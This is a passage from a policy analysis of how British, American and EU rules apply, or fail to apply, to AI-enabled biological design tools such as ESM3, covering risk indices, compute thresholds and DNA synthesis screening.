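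But those rules apply to organisms, laboratories and weapons. An AI-enabled biological tool, a specialist model trained on biological data, is software that produces information. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) found no enforceable British or American rule that applies when a model produces a protein design, before anyone makes the protein. The paper came out of a hackathon and covers only four British policy documents, so it is not a thorough legal survey. It omits the UK's guidance on DNA synthesis, but including it would not have changed the result, because that guidance is voluntary and concerns the supply and use of synthetic DNA, not the models that design it.

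### What the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed

In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) published *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper by Smith, Rose and colleagues. The paper called biological tools "narrow but highly capable" and said they "will likely require a different set of interventions" from frontier models. The government had used almost the same phrase in paragraph 67 of its response, but with "may" instead of "will likely".

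The think tank warned that someone could misuse these tools at several stages of developing a biological weapon, and that the risks were rising quickly. It made three requests:

- AISI should assess the risks of biological tools regularly, by reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts
- AISI and UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder, should support work on technical safeguards, such as models that refuse certain requests or reserve some capabilities for approved users
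- DSIT should write guidelines for responsible development and ask developers to commit to them voluntarily

None of this would have legally bound developers. Smith and colleagues thought that nobody yet understood the risks, or the ways to reduce them, well enough to decide what a law should cover. But unlike the government in paragraph 67, the think tank proposed who should collect the missing evidence and how.

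The first request was awkward for AISI, which mainly tested models directly. Smith and colleagues did not think such tests were a practical way to assess biological tools at the time.

### Why rules for chatbots transfer badly

In August 2024 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, which explained the problem more fully. The paper argued that several methods designed for chatbots would work poorly for biological tools.

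One of these methods is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce unacceptable output. Testers of a chatbot mostly want to know whether a non-expert could use it to obtain dangerous knowledge that experts already have, but testers of a biological design tool might have to find out whether it can produce dangerous knowledge that nobody has yet. A successful test would create a new hazard, and checking the result could require a very risky experiment.

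Training compute is a less reliable guide to risk for biological tools than for language models, because biological tools vary so much in design and purpose. A regulator using a compute threshold could overlook a small, risky tool while imposing duties on a large, harmless one.

Regulation is also hard because research groups in many countries build biological tools, often cheaply. Voluntary commitments would work only if all of these groups followed the same norms, and a strict law in one country might prompt some of them to move to another. Most of the leading tools are open source, and users can generally remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. This limits what CLTR's proposed research on safeguards could achieve, at least for tools that their developers no longer control.

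Halstead concluded that if governments decided safeguards were necessary, they would have to rely especially heavily on regulation. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the UK government's decision to put general-purpose developers first, since voluntary agreements are easiest to reach with those developers.

Halstead's immediate proposals were still modest. Governments should regularly review published research for signs of dangerous capabilities, keep the results private, and require companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders. Halstead noted that AISI was already supporting some work on biological tools but had reported little about it.

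Biological tools also create a different kind of danger from chatbots. Some of them might help experts do things nobody can do yet, whereas a chatbot might help a novice do what experts already can. In 2024, novices were unlikely to use the specialist tools successfully, because the tools required both biological knowledge and programming skill. Halstead expected that general-purpose AI might eventually remove this barrier by running the tools for novices. In Anthropic's 2026 protein design experiment, Claude ran the specialist software itself, so users now need less programming skill than they did in 2024.

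### The Global Risk Index

The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by Webster and colleagues, appeared in 2025. It was the kind of survey that both papers had recommended, though the think tanks CLTR and RAND carried it out jointly rather than the government.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) divides the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. It identifies 1,131 tools and assesses 57 of the most advanced more closely. It scores each of these on how far its capabilities lend themselves to misuse and on how mature and available it is. A composite score determines each tool's final rating.

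RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave 13 of the 57 tools (23%) its highest rating, "Red". Another 15 (26%) were "Amber", meaning they warranted a case-by-case follow-up assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight of the 13, were open source.

These ratings describe the potential for misuse, not actual misuse. The 23% figure covers only tools chosen for being advanced, and Halstead thought most biological tools posed limited risks. Outsiders can't check individual ratings because the researchers did not name the 57 tools. Manlangit and colleagues took this to be a deliberate precaution, since a public list of the most dangerous tools could help people who want to cause harm.

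The government's narrow category in Box 1 covers highly capable tools, and all 57 tools were at or near the front of their field. Yet the researchers saw no need for immediate action on about half of them. A law that placed duties on every highly capable narrow model in biology might cover more than twice as many tools of no immediate concern as tools of high concern. Any sensible rule would depend mainly on potential harm, a condition the government left out of Box 1.

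The index also shows that a British law alone could achieve little. The 57 tools came from 24 countries, and the full set of 1,131 from 76. A British duty on developers would not cover most of these tools, and anyone in Britain could still download the open ones. Most of the 57 came out in the 18 months before the research, so a fixed list of dangerous tools would soon be out of date. RAND is now developing an observatory that will assess new tools continuously, publishing summaries but sharing detailed results only with trusted government users.

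### The American threshold for biological models

The United States briefly had a rule for biological models. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps) to train. For models trained "primarily on biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. The order covered one kind of narrow AI without defining narrowness, because the lower threshold depended on the training data rather than on how many tasks the model could perform.

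Developers above the threshold had to describe their plans and how they managed risk, including how they looked for dangerous capabilities and protected the model from theft. But no regulation required them to assess the risks of a biological tool or to withhold a dangerous one.

In August 2024, Halstead found only three publicly known models that seemed to exceed 10²³ operations: ESM3, xTrimoPGLM-100B and Galactica. Halstead thought the rule might apply to just one of them. In 2025, the Global Risk Index gave 13 tools its highest rating. More models may have crossed the threshold by then, and nobody outside the project knows how many of the 13 had. Still, Zakaria notes that developers can build many biological tools with modest compute, so even the lower threshold probably missed some of the tools that most needed attention.

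President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before there was much public evidence of how well the rule worked. Manlangit and colleagues found that the US government had not replaced the order's provisions on AI and biosecurity with anything equivalent.

### ESM3 under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains stronger duties, but they may not apply to ESM3, a protein model that fits the UK's definition of highly capable narrow AI well. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and the official code of practice includes biological attacks among the risks to consider. These duties apply only to models that count as general-purpose.

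The European Commission's guidelines give two indicative conditions for a general-purpose model: it took more than 10²³ operations to train, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, puts the training compute of the largest version of ESM3 at 10²⁴ operations. The more exact figure is 1.07 × 10²⁴, nearly 11 times the first threshold and about a ninth of the second. So the model uses enough compute to count as general-purpose, but it produces proteins, not text.

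Hopkins suggests two ways around the language condition. The Commission could accept protein sequences as a language, since the guidelines don't specify human language. Or it could use an exception for models that show "significant generality", on the grounds that ESM3 works across the sequence, structure and function of proteins.

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, are more doubtful. They point out that the Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which suggests it had human language in mind. The guidelines also list models trained specifically on physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose. Their reading seems the more natural one, even though they would like the Act to cover ESM3.

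The Act itself leaves more room to count ESM3 as general-purpose. One of its recitals, which explain the purpose of the law, treats models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as general if they were trained in a certain way on large amounts of data. An annex lists biological sequences among the types of data relevant to systemic risk. The Commission could therefore designate ESM3 as a systemic risk even below 10²⁵ operations, but it would first have to accept that a model confined to protein science is general-purpose.

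The two papers disagree about which version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, while Hopkins attributes it to the largest, which has 98 billion. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or small unit, of data. One pass through ESM3's 771 billion tokens would therefore take about 4.5 × 10²³ operations for the largest version and 6.5 × 10²¹ for the smallest. The smallest would have needed about 165 passes to reach the published figure, so Hopkins is almost certainly right. The table uses these estimates.

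| Rule | Threshold in operations | Largest ESM3 (about 10²⁴) | Open ESM3 (probably about 10²²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, biological models | 10²³ | Above | Below |
| US order, other models | 10²⁶ | Below | Below |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose | 10²³, plus language | Above, but no human language | Below, and no human language |
| EU Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Below | Below |

EvolutionaryScale offered the larger versions only through its own service, with safety filters, while anyone could copy the smallest. The larger versions should do better on hard tasks, but a threshold of 10²³ operations would cover a version whose use the company could control and leave out the smallest.

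Among other remedies, Qureshi and colleagues suggest amending the Act so that a model can count as a systemic risk without being general-purpose. That would bring European law closer to the scheme in Box 1, which gives narrow models their own category. A British law could place duties on a dangerous protein model whether or not proteins count as a language.

### The case against regulating the models

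The strongest reason for caution is that biological tools are already useful in medicine and public health. The UK government's July implementation report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), describes a University of Cambridge vaccine as the first designed entirely by AI. The UK Health Security Agency uses biological tools to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which strains of bird flu might jump to humans. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that, in cancer research, a foundation model produced a new hypothesis about how cells behave, which pointed to a possible route to treatment.

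The same capability is often both useful and dangerous. Some of the Red tools in the Global Risk Index can help predict which mutations might let a pandemic virus evade immunity, which vaccine developers need to know to prepare for new variants. Denying everyone access to these tools would therefore reduce the risk of misuse but also weaken the defence against pandemics. Restricting access to approved researchers would weaken that defence less, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and the restriction would not affect copies already in circulation.

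Regulation could also be a heavy burden on universities. A small research group is unlikely to have the legal and security staff of a large AI company, and its model may earn no income to pay for them. Hopkins replies that under the EU's system only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that models developed solely for scientific research are exempt. But a research exemption would cover some of the tools that cause most concern. Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND study, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that open-source tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes, were more worrying than drug companies' proprietary ones, to which access is already restricted.

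Researchers also disagree about how large the danger is. Peppin and colleagues argued in 2025 that the biological tools of the time were unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues concluded that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they relied on the model's documentation and their own judgement rather than experiments. They acknowledged that obtaining materials and laboratory access remains a serious obstacle. In August 2026, Guerra said that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

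### Screening DNA orders instead

If the physical steps are still the main obstacle, governments can strengthen controls on those steps without restricting the models. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Under a screening scheme, a company checks that the customer is legitimate and that the order does not contain a sequence of concern. The check is the same whether the customer used a chatbot, a protein model or no AI at all, and researchers remain free to publish their tools. Halstead reports that many developers of biological tools support screening.

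Screening also has limits. Halstead warned that future design tools might produce dangerous sequences that screening systems do not recognise, so the systems would have to improve along with the tools. Customers can also order from abroad. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a US policy that applies only to federally funded science. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that US requirements could still spread, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the US.

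In October 2024, the British government published its own voluntary guidance, *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, for everyone who supplies or uses synthetic DNA in the country. In February 2026, the science minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament that DSIT was still monitoring how many organisations had adopted it (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). The month before, CLTR had presented the department with a study of the costs and benefits of screening.

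In its July implementation report, the UK government said it had surveyed organisations about their use of the guidance and would decide within 12 months whether to give it legal force. A month later, after a change of prime minister, Bloomberg reported that ministers were considering a law. One option was to amend existing legislation to make laboratories verify that their customers were legitimate and report suspicious orders, according to The Star, which carried the story as *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). No bill or consultation appears to have followed by early December 2026, and screening in the UK remains voluntary.

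In the July report, the government also committed to exploring options for legislation, "as soon as parliamentary time allows", including measures to reduce the risks of "AI-enabled biological capabilities". That phrase covers specialist tools as well as general models, which makes this the closest the government has come to proposing new rules for narrow AI in biology. But the commitment came from a policy on biological security, not from the work on AI regulation that had produced Box 1. The report does not mention guidelines for developers of biological tools, which CLTR had requested two years earlier, and the next AISI study it promises is about frontier models.

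The new government's largest announcement in this area so far is about defence. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, promises £100 million of public money for an independent laboratory, with up to £200 million more in computing, model access and support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The announcement includes no requirements for developers of biological tools.
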